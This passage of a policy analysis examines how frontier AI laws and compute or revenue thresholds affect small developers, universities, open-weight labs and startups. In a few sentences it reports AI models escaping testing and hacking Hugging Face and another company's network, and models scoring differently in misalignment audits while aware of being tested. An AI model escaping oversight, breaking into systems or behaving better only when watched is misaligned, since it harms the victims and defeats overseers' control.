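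Law firms describe the scope differently. Davis Wright Tremaine says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York, but its list does not mention fine-tuning. In *A New Era of Frontier AI Transparency and Accountability*, Ervin Cohen & Jessup says SB 53 targets any company with more than $500 million in revenue that "trains, fine-tunes, or deploys a frontier model". This is broader than the statute in at least one respect, because a company that deploys a model without training it does not meet the definition of a frontier developer.

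The narrow reading is probably right in California and New York. Both define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold, and the startup has done neither. The California Legislature also wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier. The Illinois definition omits the words about what the person has used and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". Those specifications include the original training run, so a court could more easily adopt the broad reading there.

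Small firms have less at stake in this dispute than large ones. Even on the broad reading, the startup would owe only the basic duties. But a bank with $2 billion in revenue could become a large frontier developer by spending $14,000 on fine-tuning. It would then have to publish a safety framework and, in Illinois, pay for an annual audit.

The original developer's duties are also uncertain. According to the committee, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked the legislature to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The final law contains no such statement.

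SB 1047 and the EU instead chose explicit numbers, which are arbitrary but which a startup can apply without a lawyer. Under the California bill, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model became responsible for the result only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the startup's model, a third would be 4 × 10^25 operations, or about $56 million. If the company cannot find out the original training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold.

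### The case for exempting small developers

Exemptions keep fixed compliance costs from deterring companies that pose little risk. The case for them is strongest for companies below the compute threshold, because compliance costs that barely matter next to the cost of a frontier training run could stop a small project that adapts an existing model. The compute threshold therefore provides most of the protection for small developers, while the revenue threshold helps a much smaller group that could usually afford to comply.

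For that group, staff may be a bigger constraint than money. If the framework, risk assessments and quarterly summaries occupied four people, that would be a tenth of Developer A's workforce. The lab might also have to use researchers who are training its model, because few people have the expertise to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

Regulators also have limited attention. New York has set up an office to run its law, and the Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If seven companies each send a summary every quarter, the office has 28 to read each year. If 300 companies had to send them, it would have 1,200, mostly about models far less capable than the leading ones. Its staff would then be more likely to miss an important warning.

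Exempting a developer from quarterly summaries is safe only if its models are unlikely to be dangerous. The California Legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that it might then need to pass another law. In the meantime, the lower tier provides a safeguard by requiring low-revenue developers above the 10^26-operation threshold to report critical incidents, which imposes almost no burden unless one occurs.

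## Do the thresholds still separate small developers from dangerous models?

The thresholds are based on the assumptions that a dangerous model takes an enormous training run and that only a large company can pay for one. Both are weakening. Computing is getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more developers each year. Training methods are also improving, so a developer can reach a given capability with less computing and stay below the threshold.

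### More models above the line

A run just above 10^26 operations costs Developer A, the invented lab with 40 staff and no sales, about $140 million. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost $70 million in mid-2029 and $35 million at the end of 2031, an amount many more companies can raise.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, had identified over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about ten models above 10^26 in 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. One company can release several models a year, so the number of regulated developers should grow more slowly than the number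 of models.

Whether this growth is a failure depends on the threshold's purpose. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will probably be more capable than one trained with 10^26 today. If today's model is dangerous enough to regulate, so is the later one, and the law should cover it. But a legislature may care mainly about the most advanced models at any given time, because nobody has had time to prepare for what they can do. A 10^26 model will be ordinary in 2030, so the threshold would no longer single out those models.

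Ball and Ramakrishnan lean towards the second view in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They argue that leaving a threshold unchanged would divert regulators from the most worrying systems and burden companies far from the frontier.

### Frontier models below the line

More concrete evidence of the opposite problem came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer published internal data on the company's model training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

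Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders often overestimate the company's training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the figures include reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by trial and reward. The state laws also count that stage, so the models are below the threshold.

The claim covers only "most" models, so some may still exceed 10^26, and a commenter in the same thread guessed that the largest Claude models do. One such model would be enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer, since its revenue is far above $500 million. But California requires transparency reports only for frontier models, and most of this year's Claude releases would not count. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, but another company in the same position could release equally capable models without publishing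 any.

The gap may widen. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A company with $20 billion in revenue could then avoid every duty in laws aimed at such companies.

The disclosure also casts doubt on the forecasts of model counts, because they depend on outside estimates of compute. If those estimates are too high, fewer models have crossed the thresholds than the forecasters thought.

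### How fast a capability gets cheaper

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. A later estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), is about sixfold. If *g* is the yearly gain and a capability needs *C* operations today, then after *t* years it needs

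*C* / *g*^*t*

At a sixfold gain each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. It would fall below Europe's threshold of 10^25 after about 15 months. At the slower rate, it would still take 1.25 × 10^25 operations in two years and would fall below the threshold after about 27 months.

At Developer A's prices, two years of decline at the faster rate would cut the cost of the run from $140 million to $3.9 million, even if chips get no cheaper. None of the three state laws would then apply to the model, whoever trained it. In Europe, the developer would have only the lighter duties unless the Commission designated the model individually. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts this power with the American approach.

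Falling training costs make the small-developer exemption both more dangerous and more valuable, because the developers who could newly afford to train a dangerous model are also the ones a fixed compliance cost would hurt most. A $2 million compliance cost adds 1.4% to the cost of a $140 million training run but more than half to that of a $3.9 million one.

The sixfold figure may overstate what a newcomer can do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. A startup training with 10^24 operations may therefore gain less from a technique than a leading company measured at 10^26. The startup also has to learn the technique, which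 the leading company may keep secret.

A $3.9 million training run does not make a startup a serious competitor. By 2028 the leaders will be selling better models, and customers will want those. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The cost of catching up with the leaders may hardly fall, but the cost of reaching a fixed level of danger does, and safety laws are meant to address that danger.

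Less compute doesn't make a model better behaved either. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models for misaligned behaviour, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored worst (3.19, where lower is better) and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored best (2.67), 机器之心 reports. The evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. A small, badly behaved model may still be too weak to do much damage.

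### Anthropic's 10^25 proposal

Anthropic had already asked for a lower compute threshold. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which is written mainly for the US federal government. It would cover a developer that meets two conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

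The compute threshold and the size test make up for each other's faults. A compute threshold of 10^25 covers efficient frontier models that a threshold of 10^26 misses. Alone, it would also cover any developer able to spend about $14 million on a training run, and hundreds of models could exceed it within two years. The size test excludes the smaller developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as covered. Amazon and Microsoft probably belong on the list too, since both train large models and have enormous research budgets.

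The spending test can also cover a lab that has billions of dollars but no customers. Safe Superintelligence would be covered if it spent more than $1 billion in a year, whereas California's revenue test would put it in the lower tier however much it spent. Developer A, which has $2 billion, would be covered only if it spent more than half of that in a single year.

The proposal is weaker than California's law in that it has no lower tier, so Developer A would have no duties under it, not even to report incidents. State laws could still cover Developer A, because Anthropic opposes overriding those laws unless Congress passes something at least as strict as its framework.

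David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, has attacked the lower threshold. After a draft bill based on the framework leaked in October, he wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). Sacks's warning is hard to accept if the bill keeps the framework's size test, because very few startups earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion on research. It would be a good objection to a 10^25 threshold with no size test, or to a bill whose size test a later Congress might remove.

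Sacks also argued on 30 November that 10^25 is about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 operations of leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure four days later weakened this argument, because some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold.

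### Is a model safer because its developer is small?

A size test exempts small developers regardless of what their models can do. Chilson (2025), in *More on SB 53*, objects that if the danger comes from a model's capabilities, a model trained with 10^26 operations is no safer when a lean startup trains it. Chilson thinks the risks are small and the law's burdens outweigh its benefits for companies of every size, but argues that a legislature that does believe in the risks has no reason to exempt a developer for having low revenue.

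This seems right for several of the risks that California's law covers. The number of paying customers a dangerous model had does not matter to a thief who copies its weights, and a 40-person lab may even be easier to steal from than a large one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that safety often depends more on the systems and processes around a model than on the model itself. When hundreds of millions of people and businesses use one system, a single flaw can disrupt all of them at once, and such systems mostly come from the largest companies. This justifies stricter rules for widely used models, but it doesn't cover a lab that keeps a very capable model to itself and loses control of it.

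The better defence of the exemption is that compliance has fixed costs. Chilson grants that an exemption could encourage newcomers to attempt very large runs. For now, few companies with little revenue can train at 10^26 operations, so exempting them adds little risk. The defence will weaken as training gets cheaper and more of these companies can reach that scale.

California's legislature has acknowledged that it may need a later law for smaller companies' models, so Chilson advises companies to plan as though the exemption will narrow or vanish. If investors take that advice, they will budget for the full duties, so the exemption is already worth less to a startup than it appears.

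Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for planning that way. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, after its own models escaped from testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A month later, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Neither step necessarily affects small developers, but both reopen questions that the 2025 compromise had settled.

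Chilson also objects that California counts a company's entire revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. About 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, among them banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of them would have to meet the full requirements if it trained a frontier model, which at the margin discourages them from trying. A startup with the same model and $50 million in sales would have to meet only the basic requirements.

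The practical effect is probably tiny. A retailer is covered only if it also exceeds the compute threshold, and Chilson expects nearly all such companies to license a model instead of building one. If a retailer were willing to spend $140 million on a training run, another few million for compliance would be unlikely to deter it. Anthropic's proposal avoids the problem by counting only AI-derived revenue, but ordinary accounts don't include that figure. A company whose search engine uses AI to choose advertisements could argue for almost any number.

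A large company could also exploit the exemption by paying a small, independent lab to train a model for it. The lab's revenue would determine which duties applied, as long as neither company controlled the other.

### Would developers stop just below a threshold?

A threshold creates a cliff effect when barely crossing it brings many new obligations at once. Some firms will then choose to stay just below it, which economists call bunching. The best-known study of bunching concerns French labour law.

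French firms with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff, and follow extra procedures for collective dismissals. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied firms between 1995 and 2007 and found a cluster just below that size. Fewer than half as many firms had 50 employees as had 49. They built a model in which better managers run larger firms, and used the size of the cluster to estimate how much the rules cost firms.

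The rules cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour would. Garicano and colleagues estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP if French wages were as slow to fall as they seemed to be, and 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained because their larger rivals bore the cost and wages were lower.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) argued in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* that much of the cluster at 49 came from firms under-reporting their workforce. If so, the rules did less economic damage, but they also protected fewer workers than they should have.

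An AI developer has little reason to hold its revenue below $500 million. Suppose the full duties cost $5 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns. An extra $25 million in sales would then cover the duties, so the company gains by staying below the threshold only if its revenue would otherwise fall between $500 million and $525 million. A company whose sales triple from $300 million to $900 million in a year passes that range within the year. Investors would also punish a company for refusing to grow. A company near the threshold might still delay a few invoices from December to January, which would put off the full duties for a year without harming customers.

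Many of the French firms were growing slowly, and the cost of the rules kept rising as they hired. By contrast, the cost of a safety framework hardly rises with sales, so it soon becomes small relative to a growing AI company's revenue.

Developers can bunch below a compute threshold much more easily. A developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could trim it by 5% and stay below the threshold. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, that would set the developer back only about ten days. Halving a run of 2 × 10^26 would set it back nearly five months, which a company in a close race would be reluctant to accept.

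Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a compute threshold leaves open, such as whether to count the computing used to generate synthetic training data, or a failed stretch of training that the developer has to repeat. A company near the threshold might be able to stay below it without trimming anything, by choosing the answers that lower its total. A regulator would then have to audit the company's training records, which would take both of them time without making any model safer.

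Large developers have more reason than small ones to keep their models under the threshold of 10^26 operations. A company with more than $500 million in revenue would avoid the full duties by keeping every model below it. A low-revenue lab in California would gain little by doing so, because the basic duties are light and weakly enforced. Anthropic's figures don't look like an attempt to stay under the threshold, however. Many of its models used considerably less than 10^26 operations, whereas a company trying to avoid the law would have stopped just short of that number. Anthropic has also been asking governments to lower the threshold.

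### What each repair would do to newcomers

Three hypothetical developers, whose models all have the same dangerous capability, illustrate how the proposed repairs differ. Developer A trains its model with just over 10^26 operations and spends $600 million a year. Developer D has $20 billion in revenue, spends several billion on AI research, and has become efficient enough to keep every model at 5 × 10^25 operations. Developer E is a new startup with 30 staff that spends $3.9 million on a training run of 2.8 × 10^24 operations.

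| Rule | Developer A | Developer D | Developer E |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Basic duties | None | None |
| 10^25 operations, no size test | Full duties | Full duties | None |
| 10^25 operations and Anthropic's size test | None | Full duties | None |
| $1 billion in research spending | None | Full duties | None |
| Capability test | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |

Periodic updating keeps the present kind of threshold but changes the number. California already has a yearly review, and Anthropic proposes one by a federal agency. However, cheaper computing is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Raising it would exempt developers well behind the frontier, but lowering it without a size test would burden them. A newcomer planning a two-year project also can't know which rules will apply when it finishes.

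A relative threshold would adjust as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered a rule for models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and forecast that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. Such a rule would help newcomers, because it would apply to them only when they got close to the leaders. But it would miss Developer E, and applying it requires knowing the size of the largest run, which Anthropic's disclosure suggests outsiders have estimated badly.

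Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the list of companies at the frontier changes much more slowly than the models do, so legislators would not have to update the law as much. The law could also address risks that no single model creates, such as a company's failure to protect a secret training method from a foreign government.

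Newcomers would do well under this rule. Most startups would never come near the $1 billion threshold, and one that did could easily afford the $5 million compliance cost, which is 0.5% of that amount. The rule also removes any reason to shrink a training run. Diversified companies might argue about which projects count as AI research, but the leading ones spend so much that the answer would rarely change whether the rule covers them. The drawback is that Developers A and E would have no obligations under the rule, however dangerous their models are.

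A capability test would cover models based on what they can do, which directly answers Chilson's objection. Anthropic says such a threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models need less compute. Kaplan makes a related point about the limits AI companies might set for themselves. A developer can make its pretraining loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, but it must either sell a worse product or lie to score badly on broad tests of ability, according to 机器之心.

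Ranking models by loss would also put some in the wrong order. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on Anthropic's index of capabilities, at 137 against 149. A limit on loss could therefore stop the weaker model and allow the stronger one.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are sceptical of capability triggers. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and some may emerge during training, before anyone can test for them properly. If discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under regulation, the developer also has a reason not to look for one. This last problem is serious if testing is voluntary, but a law could require the test.

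Requiring capability tests would put the burden on newcomers, because every developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied, including the great majority whose models are harmless. The Future Society estimates that internal evaluations at 10^24 operations would cost €362,500, roughly a tenth of the cost of Developer E's run. A cheap general benchmark could screen out most models first, so that only the strongest needed specialist tests for biological or hacking abilities.

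The government could also pay for testing. Anthropic suggests public funding for independent evaluators and, eventually, a government body to do the evaluations itself. If that body tested small developers' models for free, Developer E would lose some time but would not have to build a testing team before it knew whether it needed one.

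## What happens to academic labs, open-weight developers and startups that build on others' models?

Most small organisations in AI will never train a frontier model, so free testing of such models would do little for them. They download the weights of models that large companies have trained, or pay for access. A frontier AI rule can still affect them by changing what those companies release and on what terms. An RFA analysis would leave out most of these effects, because it covers only the small entities that a rule regulates.

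### How far universities are from the thresholds

The typical academic AI researcher can use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at a time, and 85% have no budget for cloud computing, according to a 2024 survey that Allen and Taufer cite in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (2026). *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) similarly found that accepted papers used a median of four GPUs and that projects lasted about five months on average.

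Four chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would complete about 2 × 10^22 operations in five months. The threshold in California, New York and Illinois is about 4,500 times higher, so the chips would need 2,000 years to reach it.

Some groups have many more GPUs. The mean in the same set of papers was 46, because a few projects used enormous clusters. Among 2025 papers on language processing that reported a number, 11.7% used nine or more, according to *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). Even 46 GPUs would take about 170 years. Pooling an institution's GPUs wouldn't be enough either. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) counted an average of 355 for every 1,000 active users, and a project that used all 355 would run for more than 20 years.

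A lab with 32 chips could cross Europe's threshold for general-purpose models, 10^23 operations, in three months. The EU AI Act exempts models that a lab develops and uses solely for scientific research, but a lab that publishes its model for anyone to use may lose that exemption.

### Shared machines, joint projects and biology

A university could reach 10^26 operations only by using someone else's computers. The largest known public AI supercomputer in March 2025 was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, with 22% of the performance of the largest known company system, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). El Capitan has roughly 44,000 chips, so at the same speed per chip it could finish a run of 10^26 operations in a little over two months. However, it exists mainly for nuclear-weapons research, so a university lab is unlikely to get it for that long.

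In a joint project, the company would usually supply the chips, run the training and count as the developer. If a private university ran the training itself on donated chips, it would be the frontier developer, and its revenue might be high enough to make it a large one. Many large universities take in more than $500 million a year from tuition, grants and hospitals, all of which California counts as revenue. Such a university could be a large frontier developer under California's law and still be a small entity under the RFA. New York's original law avoided this problem by excluding accredited universities engaged in academic research.

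Biological models come much closer to a reporting threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate one of only 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because a specialised model might help somebody design a pathogen even if it was trained with far less computing. The reports in BIS's 2024 proposal would have cost about $52,000 a year, adding more than a third to the $140,000 cost of a training run that size.

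Academic researchers have since trained a model well above the biological threshold. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit that works with Stanford and two University of California campuses, released Evo 2, a model of DNA that it built with Nvidia. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, which is 22 times the biological threshold and about 2% of California's. Crossing the biological threshold had no legal consequences, because BIS had left it out of its proposal and President Trump had revoked the order a month before the release. If an agency revived the threshold, nonprofits and universities would be among the first developers it regulated, and an RFA analysis would have to count many of them.

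### What academics said, and what they have received

Academics disagreed about SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote in Fortune in August 2024 that it would harm university research. Li worried that if the law held companies responsible for how others used their models, they would stop publishing the models that universities depend on. Li also had a commercial interest as a founder of the AI startup World Labs. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three prominent AI academics, supported the bill in a public letter the same month and called it a bare minimum.

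The bill's duties would not have applied to academic labs, because no university was anywhere near its thresholds. But Li's argument was about the supply of models. Universities would still have had fewer models to work with if the companies above the thresholds had decided to publish less.

SB 53 calls for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended to help researchers, but it does not fund the cluster. The plan is due to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and even the planning requirement takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

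The federal equivalent, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, has delivered more. Allen and Taufer report that its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a centre to run the permanent version, though how it will work is still undecided. The whole award would pay for about a quarter of one training run at California's threshold. Earlier national computing programmes mostly served the most research-intensive universities, whose researchers accounted for about 71% of users and roughly three-quarters of computing time between 2014 and 2023.

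### Duties that are hard to meet once the weights are public

An open-weight developer publishes its model's weights so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. After that, the developer can't recall the model, see what people do with it or stop them from removing its safeguards. It also can't keep the model out of a particular state.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, partly because farmers could follow California's rule everywhere, keep some pigs separately for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argue that an open-weight developer has only the first option. A licence that forbids use in New York is easy to ignore, so the developer might be liable there anyway. A developer that gives its model away also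 can't pass the cost of complying on to customers. Perault and Ramaswamy work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups.

They are right about the technology but exaggerate how far the laws reach. They write that every open-source developer would have to comply with the state proposals of the time, including New York's RAISE Act. That bill's $100 million spending threshold excluded almost all the startups and volunteers they want to protect.

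The laws also make some allowance for open weights:

| Duty | Problem for an open-weight developer | How the laws deal with it |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting the model down | The developer can't switch off other people's copies | SB 1047 limited the duty to copies the developer controls, and SB 53 has no such duty |
| Securing the weights | Anyone can already download them | SB 53's framework has to cover only unreleased weights |
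| Reporting incidents | The developer can't see how people use their copies | California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident |
| Documenting the model | None, since the developer can do this before release | Europe excuses open-source models from part of it, unless they pose systemic risk |

The drawback of the allowance for incident reports is that regulators will probably hear less about open models, which are also the ones nobody can withdraw. A company that serves a model from its own computers can watch for misuse, but an open-weight developer may learn of an incident from the news or not at all. Testing before release is therefore more important for an open-weight developer than for a company that can fix its model later.

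A small nonprofit is still far from triggering these duties. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle nonprofit, published OLMo 2 32B in March 2025. The model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, so training took roughly 1.2 × 10^24 operations. A nonprofit that released such a model today would have no obligations under the three state laws, but in Europe it would need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

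The nonprofit would face its first serious burden at about nine times that scale, when it reached Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations. At that point it would lose the open-source exemption and take on the full duties. The Future Society's estimates suggest that complying would cost around €1 million, on top of about $14 million for the training run. In the United States, the nonprofit could train a model another ten times larger before it owed a basic transparency report, and it would not have to write a safety framework unless its revenue passed $500 million.

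### Prices and contract terms for startups

Developers' compliance costs would add little to what startups pay for access to models, though startups often worry about this. If the full duties cost a developer with $20 billion in revenue $5 million a year, it could recover the whole amount by raising prices 0.025%. A startup that spends $500,000 a year on access would pay $125 more. With a supplier that has only just passed $500 million in revenue, the increase would be 1%, or $5,000. Even these increases assume that the developer can pass on the whole cost. In the Cournot model, a fixed cost raises prices only if it drives a developer out of the market, because it doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer.

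Contracts with model developers could raise a startup's costs. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports gives a developer reason to require its customers to report problems within a day or two. The developer might also ask them to keep records of what their users do.

Developers gained a reason in June 2026 to impose much stricter terms on startups that build on their models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those working in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody within hours, according to a letter from five senators dated 3 August (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). A developer that wants to avoid another worldwide shutdown could start collecting its users' nationalities and require startups to collect them from their own users.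 Nobody has yet required this of startups that build on AI models. An i2Coalition member estimated that adding identity checks would cost $1 million or more, which would be far more than a startup would pay under any plausible price rise.

### Delays and early access for others

The App Association (2025), a trade group for app makers whose sponsors include Apple, says three-quarters of its members use generative AI. It worries that regulation will delay the models they build on, and points to Europe, where Apple initially held back some AI features and Meta held back models that handle images as well as text. These delays are poor guides to the effects of a frontier AI rule. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and Meta complained of an unpredictable regulatory environment in general. California's law doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

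With staged access under the federal voluntary framework, trusted partners may get a model before the public does, and a startup's competitor might be one of them. If a leading model stays ahead of its rivals for four months, a competitor that gets it a month early has access the startup lacks for a quarter of that time.

Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* reports on a roundtable of founders in New York on 3 June 2026, the day after the executive order. Mehdi Jamei, who runs the startup Veris AI, said startups should get access before the public does. Dmitri Mirakyan, a co-founder of Creed, saw "a lot of trying to use regulation to create a wider barrier of entry". He thought the most valuable AI law would be one that helped people change careers. The American Innovators Network, which lobbies for startups, sponsored the event, so the guests were not a random sample.

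On 26 June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's two models, for a defined set of trusted partners, and it lifted the remaining controls four days later, according to the senators. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration.

Security is a good reason for some staging. If a model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, the people who maintain that software need time to repair it before attackers can use the model. Giving every startup early access would amount to releasing the model. A narrower answer would be to reserve some early places for small security companies, which need the model as much as large ones do.

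A startup can protect itself against a sudden shutdown by running a model whose weights it has already downloaded. Many of the cheap and capable open-weight models are Chinese, which worries members of both parties in Congress. In their letter, published by Senator Schiff's office, the five Democrats warned that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. Five days earlier, Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, had written to the Commerce Secretary about American companies' growing reliance on them. The Democrats also wrote that when OpenAI's models broke into another company's network in July, the victim had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. In that case, the obstacle was the developers' precautions rather than a government order.

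### What startups could gain

Putting safety duties on the developer can save its customers work. If 1,000 startups built on the same model and each spent $5,000 checking it for dangerous abilities, they would spend $5 million in total, as much as the developer's full duties might cost in a year. Most of those checks would repeat one another. The developer also knows how it trained the model and can fix the problems it finds.

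The published reports would help a startup answer questions from its customers, such as a bank that wants to know who tested the underlying model. But the reports on catastrophic risk contain little of what a startup needs to know. A company selling hospital software cares more about how often the model misreads a dosage than about whether it could help build a weapon. The EU AI Act is more useful to startups because it requires developers to give technical information to companies that build on their models, although many open-source developers are exempt.

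Startups might also benefit from a predictable rule if the alternative is another order like the one in June. The five senators want a law with public criteria for restricting a model and a way for the affected company to appeal. A startup could plan around such a law more easily than around a shutdown with no notice.

### Do 50 different state laws hurt small firms most?

Participants at the New York roundtable also complained that each state writes its own rules. A company that sells nationwide has to understand all of them, and the cost of doing so is largely fixed. There are more than 12,000 sales-tax jurisdictions, for example, and a small online shop can owe tax in many of them. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Comments on the Department of Justice's (DOJ) Request for Information* (2025) describe one small business that reported spending $516,000 to collect $191,000 in tax for other states.

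The effect of AI laws on a small firm depends largely on which ones it has to follow. States passed 145 AI-related laws in 2025, according to a letter from Representative Evans's office to the Commerce Secretary. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes the laws states are now pursuing, including rules on chatbots that talk to children, on employers' use of AI and on preventing catastrophes. The first two kinds concern how people use AI, so they can apply to a ten-person company that has never trained a model. For example, a firm that sells software for screening job applicants might face different rules in every state where its customers hire.

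Only the third kind is a frontier AI rule. Three states have one, with the same thresholds. A startup below 10^26 operations has no duties under any of them, and it would have none if the other 47 states copied the text. It might pay a lawyer to confirm this. Four hours on each of the three laws, at the $157 an hour that the Commerce Department used in 2024, comes to less than $2,000.

The burden of a patchwork of state frontier laws would fall on large developers and those close to becoming large. If the full duties cost $5 million in one state and each similar law elsewhere adds 10% of that, complying in three states would cost $6 million. If every state instead required its own tests and audit, the cost could approach $15 million, or 3% of revenue for a developer that had just reached $500 million.

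Surveys about the patchwork of state laws asked mostly about AI use. Crenshaw and Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, report that 65% of small businesses are concerned about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. Faced with rules like those in Colorado and California, a third said they would scale down their use of AI, and another fifth said they would be less likely to use it at all. The Colorado law concerns discrimination by AI systems, and the California rules that the Chamber discusses come from the state's privacy regulator. SB 53 would cost a small business in California nothing, while the Chamber estimates that the regulator's AI rules, together with new privacy and cybersecurity requirements, would cost it nearly $16,000 a year.

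The Chamber's economic forecasts have the same limitation. It estimated that applying Colorado's requirements nationwide could eliminate 92,000 jobs by slowing small firms' investment in AI, or up to 713,000 if productivity fell by 1%. The gap suggests that the estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. Colorado's law also has not taken effect as planned. After Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026, a court blocked enforcement and lawmakers advanced a narrower replacement, according to a June commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation.

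The SBA Office of Advocacy's examples are also laws on AI use, such as California's requirement that businesses disclose when a customer is talking to a bot. Josh Schwartz, who runs the startup Phaselaw, complained at the roundtable about privacy laws. A small firm may well have trouble keeping up with dozens of rules on hiring tools and chatbots, but these complaints are not evidence about the cost of frontier AI rules.

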